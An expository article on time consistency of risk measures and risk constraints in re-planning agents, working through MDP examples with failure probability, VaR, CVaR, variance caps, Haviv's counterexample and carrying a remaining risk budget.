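# Time consistency of risk constraints for agents that re-plan

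## Risk measures, re-planning and what time consistency means

A decision maker's risk measurements over several stages are time consistent if a future that is riskier than another in every possible next state is also at least as risky today. The idea comes from economics and mathematical finance, and it matters to engineers because many automated systems plan more than once. A designer who limits the risk of a whole episode, for instance by requiring that a vehicle crash on at most 5% of its trips, usually checks the limit against the vehicle's initial plan. The vehicle then drives for a while, solves its decision problem again from the state it has reached, and follows the new plan. Following part of the old plan and then the new one is not guaranteed to meet the limit.

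Suppose a vehicle plans a two-leg trip with a 5% limit on the probability of a crash. Its first plan accepts a 4% chance of a crash on the first leg and 1% on the second, for a total of 4.96% (0.04 + 0.96 × 0.01). If it survives the first leg and plans again with a fresh 5% limit, it may accept a 5% chance on the second leg, which raises the crash probability for the whole trip to 8.8%.

Re-planning of this kind is routine in control engineering. *A Framework for Time-Consistent, Risk-Averse Model Predictive Control* (Chow and Pavone, 2015) is about a method in which the controller solves a finite-horizon problem from the current state at every sampling instant and applies only the first control of the solution.

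### The decision problem

The standard model of an agent that acts under uncertainty is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action, and a cost for every step. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions based on either the current state alone or the whole history so far. The total cost of an episode is the sum of the costs of its steps. Since the next states are random, the total cost under a given policy is also random, and a designer who cares about risk cares about its distribution.

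As an example, a delivery vehicle leaves a depot and reaches a fork, which is dry with probability 0.9 and icy with probability 0.1. At the fork it can take the mountain pass or the valley road. When the road is dry, the pass gives a total trip cost of 10. On ice, the vehicle gets over the pass late with probability 0.6, for a total cost of 40, and crashes with probability 0.4, for a total cost of 200. The valley road is slow and safe, and its total cost is always 120. The bold policy always takes the pass. The cautious policy takes the pass when the fork is dry and the valley road when it is icy.

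Once the policy is fixed, the possible courses of events form a scenario tree. The root is the present, each node is a history up to some time, and each leaf is one complete episode. Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian (2012), in *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures*, set out their whole analysis on such trees. Under the bold policy, the vehicle's tree has two nodes after the root (dry fork, icy fork) and three leaves, with costs 10, 40 and 200. A random cost assigns a number to each leaf, and a risk assessment made at a node depends only on the leaves below it. Two histories that end in the same state still occupy different nodes, so a tree grows much faster than the MDP behind it. With ten possible disturbances per step, it has a million leaves after six steps, so it is useful mainly for definitions and small examples.

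### Failure probability, value at risk and CVaR

A risk measure turns an uncertain cost into one number, where higher is worse. The simplest one in safety work is the failure probability, the chance that the episode ends in a state the designer has marked as a failure. The bold policy has a failure probability of 0.1 × 0.4 = 4%. A specification sets a failure bound δ, the largest failure probability allowed over the whole episode. If δ = 5%, the bold policy meets this bound.

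Value at risk (VaR) looks at the size of the cost. At level ε it is the smallest number m that the cost exceeds with probability at most ε:

VaR_ε(X) = inf { m : P(X > m) ≤ ε }.

For the bold policy at ε = 5%, the VaR is 40, because the cost exceeds 10 with probability 10%, which is above the 5% limit, and exceeds 40 with probability 4%. The VaR depends on the probability of the crash but not on how far its cost exceeds 40, so it would still be 40 if the crash cost 2,000 instead of 200.

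Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at tail fraction ε repairs this by averaging the cost over the worst ε share of outcomes. Other authors call it average value at risk (AVaR), expected shortfall or CTE (conditional tail expectation). Formally it is the average of the VaR over all levels from 0 to ε:

CVaR_ε(X) = (1/ε) ∫₀^ε VaR_s(X) ds.

The worst 5% of the bold policy's outcomes are the 4% of crashes and a further 1% of late arrivals, so its CVaR is (0.04 × 200 + 0.01 × 40) / 0.05 = 168. If a crash cost 2,000 instead of 200, the CVaR would be 1,608. Textbooks often describe CVaR as the expected cost given that the cost is at least the VaR. Iancu and colleagues note that this is correct when no single outcome has positive probability, but every outcome in the vehicle's tree does. Here the textbook description gives (0.06 × 40 + 0.04 × 200) / 0.10 = 104, because it averages over the worst 10%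 of outcomes instead of the worst 5%, so using it in a discrete model can understate the risk.

| | Bold policy | Cautious policy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | 19.4 | 21 |
| Failure probability | 4% | 0% |
| VaR at 5% | 40 | 120 |
| CVaR at 5% | 168 | 120 |

The bold policy is better here under expected cost and VaR, but the cautious one is better under failure probability and CVaR. The choice of measure can determine which policy an agent follows even before it re-plans.

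### Coherence and the worst-case form

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a sensible risk measure should have, and called a measure with all four coherent. The properties are stated here for costs. If one cost is at least as high as another in every outcome, its risk is at least as high (monotonicity). Adding a sure amount to a cost adds the same amount to its risk (translation invariance). Multiplying a cost by a non-negative factor multiplies its risk by the same factor (positive homogeneity). The risk of a weighted average of two costs is never more than the same weighted average of their risks (convexity). Given positive homogeneity, convexity is equivalent to requiring that the risk of two costs together never exceed the sum of their separate risks.

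VaR violates the last of these. Suppose each of two vehicles has an independent 4% chance of damage costing 100 and otherwise costs nothing. The VaR at 5% is 0 for each vehicle. The chance that at least one suffers damage is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%, so the VaR of the pair is 100. A manager who approves each vehicle separately has therefore approved a fleet that fails the same test. CVaR is coherent, and it gives 80 for each vehicle and about 103 for the pair.

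A theorem connects these axioms to planning. When the number of outcomes is finite, a risk measure is coherent exactly when there is a set Q of probability models such that

ρ(X) = max over q in Q of E_q[X].

Each model q assigns its own probabilities to the outcomes, and the risk of X is the largest expected cost under any model in the set Q, which Chow and Pavone call the risk envelope. If Q contains only the designer's own model, the risk is the ordinary expected cost; if it contains every possible model, the risk is the cost of the worst outcome. CVaR lies in between, with a set containing every model that raises the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most 1/ε. At ε = 5% this factor is 20, so for the bold policy the worst model raises the probability of a crash from 4% to 80% and assigns the remaining 20% to late arrival. The expected cost is then 0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × 40 = 168,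 as before.

A planner with a coherent risk measure therefore plans as if against an opponent who can change the probabilities within fixed limits. In a problem with several stages, it matters a great deal whether the opponent must commit to one change at the start or can choose a new one at every node.

### Static measures, dynamic measures and time consistency

A static risk measure is applied once, to the total cost of the episode. The figures in the table all come from static measures. A dynamic risk measure is a sequence of risk measures, one for each time step, each using what is known by then. The measure at time t is written ρ_t, and its value is a collection of numbers, one for each node at that stage.

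The obvious way to get a dynamic measure is to apply a static one afresh at every node, to the distribution of cost below that node. Iancu and colleagues note the advantages of this approach, which are that there is only one measure to specify and explain, and that it is easy to fit to data. They write that it is by far the most common approach in financial risk management, typically as a ten-day VaR at the 1% level. An agent does the same thing when it re-plans from each new state with the same criterion.

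The numbers this produces at different nodes need not fit together. Time consistency is the demand that they do. A dynamic measure is time consistent if, for every time t and every pair of costs X and Y,

ρ_{t+1}(X) ≥ ρ_{t+1}(Y) at every node of stage t+1 implies ρ_t(X) ≥ ρ_t(Y) at every node of stage t.

Time consistency means that if one future is at least as risky as another in every state that can come next, it is at least as risky now. Chow and Pavone state the same condition for streams of costs. If two streams agree up to some stage, and the first is no riskier than the second from that stage on, the first is no riskier at any earlier time.

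Dynamic programming, the usual way to solve an MDP, works from the last step back to the first and keeps the best continuation at each state. This is sound only if a better continuation in every next state can never make the present worse, so a planner needs time consistency to split the problem into stages this way.

Expected cost is time consistent because the expectation now is an average of the expectations at the next nodes. The failure probability is also time consistent, since it is the expected value of a cost that equals 1 on failure and 0 otherwise. Yet the vehicle on the two-leg trip at the beginning of this section exceeded its bound on failure probability, because it renewed the bound halfway. A time-consistent measure keeps the ranking of futures stable, but it does not guarantee that a limit on the measure will still hold after re-planning.

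### A tree on which the ranking flips

The best-known example of inconsistency comes from *Coherent Acceptability Measures in Multiperiod Models* (Roorda, Engwerda and Schumacher, 2002). Iancu et al. and Chow and Pavone both retell it with costs in place of payoffs. A process moves up or down at each of two steps. The cost is 100 if the two moves differ and 0 if they are the same. The probability of "up" is either 0.4 at both steps or 0.6 at both steps, and the risk at any node is the larger of the two expected costs. This measure is coherent because it is a worst-case expectation over a set of two models.

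Suppose this tree describes the vehicle driving two exposed stretches of road with a badly secured load. On the first stretch, wind from the north ("up") or the south ("down") shifts the load. On the second, a gust from the same side does no harm, but one from the opposite side tips the load over, at a cost of 100. The vehicle can avoid the danger by taking a tunnel for a toll of 50, which it can enter before the first stretch or between the two.

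At the start, the probability that the gusts differ is 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48 under either model, so the risk of the open road is 48. This is less than the toll of 50, so the vehicle sets out on the open road. Suppose the first gust comes from the north. The load is now lost if the next gust comes from the south, which has probability 0.6 under one model and 0.4 under the other. The larger expected cost is 60, so the risk is now 60. By symmetry, the risk is also 60 after a first gust from the south. Paying the toll of 50 is therefore the better choice at both middle nodes, although the planner preferred the open road at the start and knew that the vehicle would reach one of these nodes.

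A vehicle that re-plans will turn into the tunnel regardless of the wind, so it is certain to lose 50. If the risk were capped at 49, the initial plan would meet the cap, with a risk of 48, but the re-planned behaviour would exceed it.

The cause lies in which models the worst case can draw on. Under the 0.4 model the expected cost is 60 after a first gust from the north and 40 after one from the south, and the average over the first gust is 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 40 = 48. Under the 0.6 model the two figures trade places and the average is 48 again. No model in the set gives 60 at both nodes, because from the start one probability has to serve for both steps. At the middle nodes the worst model is picked separately, 0.4 after a north gust and 0.6 after a south gust. Roorda and colleagues trace the flip to an interchange of two operations. The risk at the start is

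max over p of [ p × (expected cost after up) + (1 − p) × (expected cost after down) ],

with the same p inside both brackets, whereas the worst case of the later assessments has a maximum of its own inside each bracket. Moving a maximum inside a sum generally changes the result.

They also show that the difference disappears if the set of models contains every combination of one-step probabilities, with 0.4 or 0.6 allowed at the first step, after a first "up" and after a first "down". With these eight models, the risk at the start is 60, the same as at both middle nodes. Roorda and colleagues call a set that is closed under such recombination a set of product type, and they prove that a coherent measure over several periods is time consistent if and only if some set of product type represents it. Such a measure can also be computed by applying one-step measures inside one another, from the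 last step back to the first. The literature calls the result a nested risk measure.

A vehicle that has seen one gust and recomputes its risk by the stated rule gets 60 for staying on the open road, so it takes the tunnel. There is a case that the original figure of 48 was right all along. If the wind has a single probability all day, the open road has an expected cost of 48 whichever model is true, and the eight-model set includes cases the designer had ruled out, such as a wind that favours the north on the first stretch and the south on the second. A first gust from the north is even mild evidence for the 0.6 model, under which the remaining expected cost is only 40. The measure ignores that evidence because it keeps both models with equal standing after every observation. Unless the designer stops the vehicle from recomputing or changes the rule, it will still take the tunnel.

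In the same paper's second example, which uses the same tree, time inconsistency undermines a plan instead of a rating. An asset rises or falls by 10 at each step, with the same two models. A trader plans to do nothing at first and then to bet that the second move will repeat the first. Under both models this plan has an expected gain of 0.4, so at the start it looks profitable even in the worst case. After the first move, whichever way it went, the worst case comes from the model that makes a reversal more likely. The expected loss is then 2, so a trader who recomputes will never place the bet.

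These trees use a deliberately simple measure, but Iancu and colleagues note that similar counterexamples exist for other static measures applied afresh at each node. CVaR is one such measure. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the vehicle takes a ferry at a sure cost of 60 or a rough track that costs 100 with probability 0.3 and nothing otherwise, and risk is measured by CVaR at a tail fraction of 50%. The ferry has a CVaR of 60. The track does too, because its worst half of outcomes consists of 30% at 100 and 20% at 0. Before the coin is tossed, the worst half of all outcomes consists of 15% at 100 and 35% at 60, so the CVaR is 72. By CVaR, a sure cost of 65 is therefore better than the trip before the toss and worse than it afterwards, whichever route the coin picks.

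Here the risk at the start is higher than at both later nodes, whereas on the windy road it was lower. Chow and Pavone warn that a static measure can overestimate or underestimate the risk in a multistage problem. Because the error can go either way, no fixed safety margin corrects for it.

### Where the question came from

Economists first studied this problem without risk. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, concluded that a person who chooses the best plan for spending a fixed stock over time, and is free to reconsider later, will generally not stick to the plan, even if everything turns out as expected. This is because people weight a future date by its distance from the present, which shrinks as time passes. Suppose consumption now has weight 1, consumption in a year 0.6, and consumption in two years 0.5. In 1956, consumption in 1957 counts 1.2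 times as much as consumption in 1958. When 1957 arrives, it counts 1.67 times as much, so the person spends more that year than planned. Strotz proved that the person will stick to the plan in every such problem only if the weights fall at a constant rate, as in 1, 0.8, 0.64, because the ratio between the weights of any two given years then stays the same as time passes.

Strotz deliberately set aside risk and uncertainty, so the inconsistency he describes has a different source from that of the windy road, but its structure is much the same. In both cases the planner applies one rule at each date, and the weights that the rule puts on later events shift as the date moves. Strotz saw nothing irrational in the conflict itself, provided the person takes it into account, either by precommitment or by what he called consistent planning. In precommitment, the person removes later options or attaches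 a penalty to deviating. In consistent planning, he chooses the best plan among those he would follow through. Strotz thought precommitment was the better choice under certainty, but uncertainty about the future makes people want to keep their options open. An agent that re-plans because it has learned something along the way has the same reason to do so.

Researchers took up the question soon after the coherence axioms of 1999, which covered only a single period. In *Coherent Multiperiod Risk Measurement*, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (2002) argued that risk over several periods raises new issues, including the information that arrives at intermediate dates. Roorda and colleagues circulated their tree the same year. Riedel's *Dynamic coherent risk measures* (2004) added an axiom of dynamic consistency to the coherence axioms, requiring that judgements of risk not contradict one another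 over time. Roorda, Schumacher and Engwerda published the representation by sets with a product property in *Coherent Acceptability Measures in Multiperiod Models* (2005).

Authors define time consistency differently. The 2002 paper requires only that two positions with equal risk at every next node have equal risk now. For coherent measures this implies the ordered version given above, because the risk now is a monotone function of the risks at the next nodes. Outside that class the definitions are not equivalent. In *Time consistency conditions for acceptability measures*, Roorda and Schumacher (2007) worked out which of several versions imply others and proposed modifications of CVaR with stronger consistency than the original. Iancu and colleagues use the ordered version and consider it the most widely accepted, but whether a measure is called time consistent still depends on the definition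 its author uses.

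## Testing whether a risk constraint survives re-planning

The designer of a particular agent needs to know whether the agent still meets its risk bound once it re-plans. In a model with finitely many states and steps, the designer can compute the answer.

### The test

The test requires the model, the bound and the re-planning rule of the software that will run on the agent. The re-planning rule specifies when the agent solves the problem again, for instance after every step or only after a surprise, and which bound it then applies. The procedure has five steps.

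1. Solve the problem from the start under the bound. Record the plan, its expected reward and its risk.
2. Take the first action of the plan and list every state that can follow. If the re-planning rule depends on the past, for instance on damage already suffered, list histories instead of states.
3. At each listed state, compute the conditional risk of the plan the agent arrived with, which is the risk of the rest of that plan given that the agent is now in this state.
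4. At each listed state, solve the problem again exactly as the agent will, and compare the new plan with the rest of the old one. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with the new plan until the episode ends.
5. Assemble the executed policy, which in every state takes the first action of the plan the agent makes there. Compute its risk and reward from the start, and compare them with the bound and with the first plan.

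Step 4 has to follow the new plans because they can lead to states that the first plan avoids. Step 5 is necessary because two plans can differ without harm, for example when two routes have the same reward and the same risk.

In *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, Chow and Pavone (2015) call a control problem time consistent if the decisions that are optimal at the start remain optimal for the problems posed at all later times. Steps 1 to 4 check this condition state by state.

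The work grows with the number of histories, so in a large model the designer has to simulate episodes and count failures instead. The simulation must include re-planning, since simulating the first plan to its end only confirms step 1. If the true failure probability is 5% or more, the chance of seeing no failures in 59 episodes is below 5%.

### When the measure is at fault

A plan can change in step 4 because the risk measure's ranking of futures reverses. This happens with CVaR on the coin-toss trip. The trip's CVaR is 72 before the toss, but 60 afterwards for both the ferry (a sure cost of 60) and the rough track (a cost of 100 with probability 0.3).

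Suppose the vehicle can also hand its load to a carrier after the toss, for a sure cost of 65. The designer wants the lowest expected cost with a CVaR of at most 70. Accepting whatever the coin assigns has an expected cost of 45, but its CVaR of 72 exceeds the cap. The best plan within the cap is to take the ferry if the coin assigns it and use the carrier otherwise, with an expected cost of 62.5 and a CVaR of 65. But if the coin assigns the track, the vehicle re-plans and takes the track, which now has an expected cost of 30 and a CVaR of 60, within the cap. The vehicle therefore follows the policy that the cap ruled out, with a CVaR of 72, even though every check after the toss correctly gave a CVaR of 60.

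Chow and Pavone show the same pattern in a problem with only one possible policy and a cap of 0 on CVaR. The policy violates the cap at the start but meets it in both states that can come next. A planner that checks the cap only at the start would reject a policy that it would accept one step later in either state.

A cap on variance, another common risk constraint, has the same fault in a starker form. In Chow and Pavone's example, the first stage costs 0 or 10 with equal probability. One policy then incurs a further cost of 10 in either case, so the total is 10 or 20, with a variance of 25. Another incurs 20 after a first-stage cost of 0 and 10 after a first-stage cost of 10, so the total is always 20 and the variance is 0. If the cap is below 25, the planner has to choose the second policy, which adds an unnecessary cost of 10 when the first stage goes well, only to make the total as high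 as in the bad outcome. An agent that re-plans after a first-stage cost of 0 will choose the continuation that costs 10 instead of 20, because both now have a variance of 0. The executed policy then has a variance of 25, which breaks the cap.

The law of total variance explains what the later planner cannot take into account:

Var(C) = E[ Var(C | next state) ] + Var( E[C | next state] ).

The planner in the next state considers only the variance that remains within that state. The initial calculation also included the second term, the spread between the states, but later calculations leave it out. *Time-consistency in the mean-variance problem* (2023), a study of portfolio selection, attributes the inconsistency to this nonlinearity, which breaks the property of iterated expectations.

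### When the bound is at fault

Failure probability does have that property. If s runs over the states that can come next, including the state in which the agent has already failed, then

P(failure) = Σ_s P(s) × P(failure | s).

The measure therefore never reverses its ranking, but a plan that meets a bound on it at the start can exceed that bound in a later state. The equation limits only the average of the later risks to δ, so a state that the agent reaches with probability q can have a conditional failure probability of up to δ/q. Under a 5% bound, a branch with a probability of 10% can therefore have a 50% risk of failure if the rest of the plan carries no risk.

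An agent that applies the original δ in its new state is solving a problem with a different constraint. If the rest of its old plan has a conditional risk below δ, the agent may take more risk. If the conditional risk is above δ, the constraint no longer allows the old plan, and the agent drops it. Chow and Pavone credit Osogami and Morimura with showing that a constrained problem can be time inconsistent even if the objective and the constraint both use time-consistent measures. According to the same work, this inconsistency does not arise if whatever is feasible now stays feasible later. Most bounds on a whole episode do not meet this condition.

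### Ten legs with a 5% bound

A vehicle drives ten legs. On each leg it can go fast, which earns a reward of 1 and carries a 4% chance of a crash that ends the episode, or slow, which earns nothing and carries no risk. It earns the reward at the start of the leg, and the reward on each leg counts 1% less than on the leg before. The probability of a crash over the whole episode must be at most 5%, and plans are deterministic.

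Because a crash is the only random event, a plan is a list of the legs on which the vehicle goes fast. One fast leg gives a crash probability of 4%, and two give 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%, so the bound allows only one. A planner that could randomize would use the remaining percentage point to go fast on a second leg about a quarter of the time. The vehicle's actual behavior depends on how it treats its plan.

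The committed planner solves the problem once and follows that plan to the end. Early reward counts slightly more, so the planner goes fast on leg 1 and slow on the other nine.

The naive planner solves the problem again after every leg it survives, each time with a fresh 5% risk budget. After leg 1 it has the same problem with nine legs instead of ten, and the best plan is again to go fast on the next leg and slow afterwards. This repeats on every leg, so the vehicle goes fast all the way.

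The sophisticated planner also gets a fresh 5% risk bound at every leg, but it takes into account what it will do later. It will go fast on leg 10, because the 4% risk is within the bound and no later legs remain. Going fast on leg 9 as well would raise the risk from there to 7.84%, so it goes slow on leg 9. The same reasoning applies to every earlier leg, so the planner goes fast only on the last.

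| Planner | Fast legs | Crash probability | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed | leg 1 | 4% | 1.00 |
| Naive | all ten | 33.5% | 8.04 |
| Sophisticated | leg 10 | 4% | 0.91 |

The three types correspond to cases in Strotz's work on consumption over time. The committed planner uses what he called precommitment, and the sophisticated planner uses consistent planning. The naive planner is like the person he describes who re-decides at each date without noticing the conflict with earlier plans. "Naive" and "sophisticated" are the usual labels in later economics.

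The naive planner's records would show no violations, because each of its ten plans has a correctly calculated crash probability of 4%, within the 5% bound. But the vehicle carries out only the first leg of each plan. Step 3 of the test exposes the problem after leg 1, when the rest of the committed plan has zero risk but the bound is 5%. Step 5 gives the crash probability of the executed policy, 1 − 0.96^10 = 33.5%.

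The size of the excess depends on how often the vehicle re-plans. If it re-plans only once, after leg 5, it goes fast on legs 1 and 6, and the crash probability is 7.84%. If the trip has a hundred legs and it re-plans after each one, the crash probability is 98.3%, while the other two planners stay at 4%. In general, if every new plan may carry a risk of δ, N successive plans can raise the total risk to 1 − (1 − δ)^N, which is 40% for ten plans at 5%.

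Whether naive re-planning is acceptable depends on what the designer promised. It is defensible if the promise limits the risk on the road ahead at every moment. A vehicle that has survived leg 1 faces the same road as one that starts its trip at leg 2, so it seems odd to forbid one of them what the other may do, and nothing the vehicle does now can change the risk it took on leg 1. But naive re-planning breaks a promise about the whole trip. Out of 1,000 vehicles that set out, the bound allows 50 to crash, and with naive re-planning about 335 do.

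The sophisticated planner keeps to the original risk bound, but it earns less because it postpones its one fast leg until the reward is smallest. If each leg's reward counts 1% less than the one before, the planner earns 0.91 instead of 1. If it counts 20% less, the planner earns only 0.13. The planner must also correctly forecast its own later behaviour. If an engineer changes the re-planning rule halfway through the trip, the forecast is wrong and the planner may exceed the bound.

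When a limit applies at every moment and in every outcome, the agent has no allowance to renew by re-planning, and re-planning can help it keep the limit. *Risk-Aware Conditional Replanning for Globally Constrained Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (de Nijs and Stuckey, 2020) studies agents that share a limited resource such as electric power. Its method starts from plans that respect the limit only on average, which will sometimes overload the network, and solves again only when the risk of a violation becomes too high. De Nijs and Stuckey report a higher reward than naive re-planning, with less computation and no loss of safety.

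### The rover that drives into the rocks

Re-planning can also make an agent more cautious than its original plan and greatly reduce its reward. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) describes a rover that has to pass through a cave by tunnel A or tunnel B. The model is a partially observable MDP, in which the agent does not see the state and acts on its probabilities for the possible states. Rocky ground does 10 units of damage to the wheels, and the expected damage over the mission must not exceed 5. Tunnel A has a 50% chance of being rocky. The rover's sensor is right 80% of the time, so a "rocky" reading raises the probability of rocks in tunnel A to 80% and the expected damage there to 8, while a "clear" reading lowers the expected damage to 2.

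Ho and colleagues analyse a simplified version with two main plans. Under plan A, the rover heads for tunnel A and drives through it whatever the sensor reports. This earns 12, and the expected damage is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 5, which is exactly the bound. Under plan B, the rover chooses tunnel B from the start, which earns 10 and in this version also has an expected damage of 5. Plan A is therefore optimal.

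Suppose the reading is "rocky". The rover has suffered no damage yet, so its allowance is still 5. If it follows plan A, it drives into the tunnel with an expected damage of 8, although another action would meet the bound. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction", because the agent deliberately exceeds the bound in half of all missions to earn more, while lower damage in the other half keeps the average within the bound. They stress that the cause is the problem's formulation, not the algorithm that solves it. Restricting the rover to deterministic plans does not help, since plan A is deterministic.

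If the rover solves the problem again after the "rocky" reading, tunnel A is no longer admissible and it switches to tunnel B. It avoids the planned violation, but it has already lost reward by approaching a tunnel it does not use. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, a planner that followed its original plan earned 12.00 on average, with a mean damage of 5.19 (the true value is 5, and the difference is sampling error). When the same planner re-planned at every step, it earned 6.12, with a mean damage of 3.25. Plan B, which the planner had rejected at the start as inferior, would have earned 10.

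The expected damage is a time-consistent measure, so the bound causes the inconsistency here, as it did on the ten legs. There, the rest of the plan had less risk than the bound allowed, and re-planning added risk up to the bound. After a "rocky" reading, the rest of the rover's plan has more risk than the bound allows, so re-planning rules it out.

Whether plan A is a mistake depends on what the number 5 stands for. If an operator runs hundreds of rovers and the damage is a repair bill, plan A earns the highest reward while meeting the average of 5 per mission that the operator asked for, and the error is in the re-planning. If there is one rover and nobody can repair it, the operator probably wanted to rule out driving into a tunnel that the rover already believes is rocky. Ho and colleagues have the second situation in mind when they call the behaviour unsuitable for safety-critical uses.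 They propose a recursive constraint, which applies at every history the agent can reach.

### Haviv's counterexample and what followed

The conflict between constraints and re-planning was known in operations research long before the rover. Haviv (1996), in *On constrained Markov decision processes*, showed that a constrained MDP can have a unique optimal policy that violates Bellman's principle of optimality. The principle requires that, whatever the first state and decision are, the remaining decisions are optimal for the resulting state. Because the optimal policy is unique, the designer cannot avoid the conflict by choosing another equally good one.

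*On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) reproduces the example. The agent first moves to either region 1 or state y, with equal probability. It never leaves region 1, where it earns nothing and spends 20% of its time in bad states. In state y it chooses between two actions. Action a leads to region 2, where it earns 10 per step and spends 5% of its time in bad states. Action b leads to region 3, where it earns 20 per step and spends 10% of its time in bad states. The expected share of time in bad states must not exceed 12.5%.

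At the start, the overall share is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 5% = 12.5% with action a and 15% with action b, so the only admissible plan is to choose a. An agent that re-plans in state y finds that action b has a share of 10%, which is within the bound, and twice the reward. It chooses b, and the executed policy has a share of 15%. The cause is the same as in the ten-leg example. The high share in region 1 uses up most of the allowance, but an agent that applies the full 12.5% again in state y ignores region 1.

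The example works only because the agent cannot leave the region it enters. An MDP is multichain if, under some policy, the process can settle in more than one such closed region. If the agent kept returning to the same states whatever it did, its long-run average would be the same from every state, and arriving in state y would change nothing.

Haviv concluded that the form of the constraint was wrong. Intuitively, an agent in state y should choose action b, and he saw no reason why a region it can no longer enter should restrict it. Chong and colleagues point out that Shapiro built this intuition into his definition of time consistency, which requires that decisions not depend on scenarios that the planner already knows cannot happen. Haviv recommended a sample-path constraint, under which the limit on the share must hold with probability one, not just on average. Ross and Varadarajan had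 already studied such constraints in *Multichain Markov Decision Processes with a Sample Path Constraint* (1991), and proved that if any policy meets one, a policy that depends only on the current state can meet it and come as close as desired to the best reward.

In Haviv's own example, though, no policy meets the sample-path constraint, because half of all episodes end up in region 1 with a share of 20%. Haviv noted this but did not resolve it. Chong and colleagues offer two solutions. The first keeps the original bound and tightens it in state y to the remaining 5%, which rules out action b. The second imposes constraints only in regions 2 and 3, where a decision can make a difference. Action b is then the right choice both from the start and in state y, but the share as seen from the start is 15%, so the designer has given up the original bound.

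Chong and colleagues also use a lottery to show how a bound on an average can become absurdly lenient. Chow and Pavone put numbers on a version of it. A person wins with probability 0.1 and then either squanders the money, for an enjoyment of 50 and certain bankruptcy, or saves it, for an enjoyment of 30 and a 5% risk of bankruptcy. A person who loses can also squander, for 20 and a 40% risk, or save, for 10 and a 20% risk. The probability of bankruptcy must not exceed 30%. The best plan is to squander after a win and save after a loss, with a bankruptcy probability of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 28% and an expected enjoyment of 14. A winner who solves the problem again with the same 30% will save. The plan permits squandering because winning is improbable, and with these figures it would do so for any chance of winning up to 12.5%. (Chow and Pavone's own solution is to save in both cases, which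 they value at 12. Since the plan worth 14 is within the bound, 12 cannot be the optimum of the problem they state.)

Haviv's example concerns long-run averages. *On Bellman's principle of optimality and Reinforcement learning* (Misra et al., 2023) connects it with the standard safety problem, in which an agent has to reach a target at low cost while keeping the probability of entering an unsafe set below a limit. This problem is multichain by definition, since the process ends in either the target or the unsafe set and does not move from one to the other. The conditions of Haviv's example are therefore normal in safety work. The paper treats the problem as a zero-sum game between the agent and the penalties on constraint violations, and derives a learning algorithm from it.

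### Signs of each fault

The designer can tell whether the fault is in the measure or the bound by dropping the bound and minimising the measure itself. If the plan still changes after re-planning, and the old and new plans are not tied, the fault is in the measure. When the vehicle at the coin toss minimises CVaR, it plans to use the carrier if it draws the track, but then takes the track. When it minimises failure probability or expected damage, its plan changes only between equally good options.

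The figures from step 3 can also reveal time inconsistency. Suppose a measure assigns a risk of m to a sure cost of m. If it is time-consistent, the risk at the start cannot be higher than the highest risk in the next states or lower than the lowest. A sure cost equal to the highest of those risks is at least as risky as the plan in every next state, so it must be at least as risky at the start. The same argument gives the lower bound. The open road in the wind breaks this rule because its starting risk is below the lowest later risk, and the coin-toss trip breaks it because its starting risk is above the highest. Breaking the rule shows that the measure is not time-consistent, but satisfying it in one problem does not show that the measure is time-consistent, because it may fail in another.

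If the measure is sound, the conditional risks show which way the bound will fail.

| | The plan has less risk than the bound in a later state | The plan has more risk than the bound in a later state |
|---|---|---|
| After re-planning, the agent | takes more risk | takes less risk or abandons the plan |
| Risk of the executed policy | can exceed the bound | falls below that of the first plan |
| Reward of the executed policy | higher than the first plan's | lower than the first plan's |
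| In operation | every plan passes its check, but failures accumulate with the number of re-plans | few failures, frequent changes of course after bad news, and disappointing reward |
| Examples | ten legs, Haviv's state y | rover, lottery |

Both columns can apply to the same problem, in different branches. After a "clear" reading, the rover's plan has an expected damage of 2 against a bound of 5. If the cave had a riskier but more rewarding detour, a re-planning rover would take it after that reading, while abandoning tunnel A after a "rocky" one. The detour raises the total risk and abandoning tunnel A lowers it, so the two changes can cancel out. Step 4 compares the plans state by state because an executed policy whose overall risk equals the bound may still differ from the first plan in every branch.

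## Keeping the original constraint by carrying the remaining risk budget

When re-planning breaks a bound that the designer wants to keep, the least intrusive repair is to leave the specification unchanged and have the agent store its remaining risk budget alongside its state. This budget is how much of the original allowance is left, and every new plan has to meet it instead of the original bound. The agent stores a single probability for a failure bound and a running cost for CVaR. A popular method for CVaR that stores a tail fraction instead of the running cost can miss the best policy.

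### Splitting a failure bound among the next states

Suppose the agent must keep its failure probability from now on at or below δ. Before it acts, it assigns to every state s that can come next a budget δ_s, the largest failure probability it may plan for once it gets there. The failure probability now is the average of the failure probabilities in the next states, so the agent keeps to δ if

Σ_s P(s) δ_s ≤ δ,

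where P(s) is the probability that the chosen action leads to s. A state in which the agent has already failed needs a budget of 1. After the step, the agent discards δ and plans under the budget of the state it has reached. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, divide a probability bound among next states in the same way to prove a result about VaR.

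Often only two things can happen on a step: the agent fails, with probability p, or it carries on. The rule then becomes p × 1 + (1 − p) × δ′ ≤ δ, and the largest budget after a survived step is

δ′ = (δ − p) / (1 − p).

On the ten-leg trip with a 5% bound, a fast first leg with a 4% crash risk leaves a risk budget of (0.05 − 0.04) / 0.96 = 1.04%. Another fast leg would need 4%, so the vehicle drives slowly for the rest of the trip, as its first plan prescribed. A slow leg has p = 0 and leaves the budget unchanged. The formula is easier to apply as 1 − δ′ = (1 − δ) / (1 − p), because the agent can store the required survival probability and divide it by 1 − p after each step. Subtracting p from δ instead gives 1%, which is slightly too strict.

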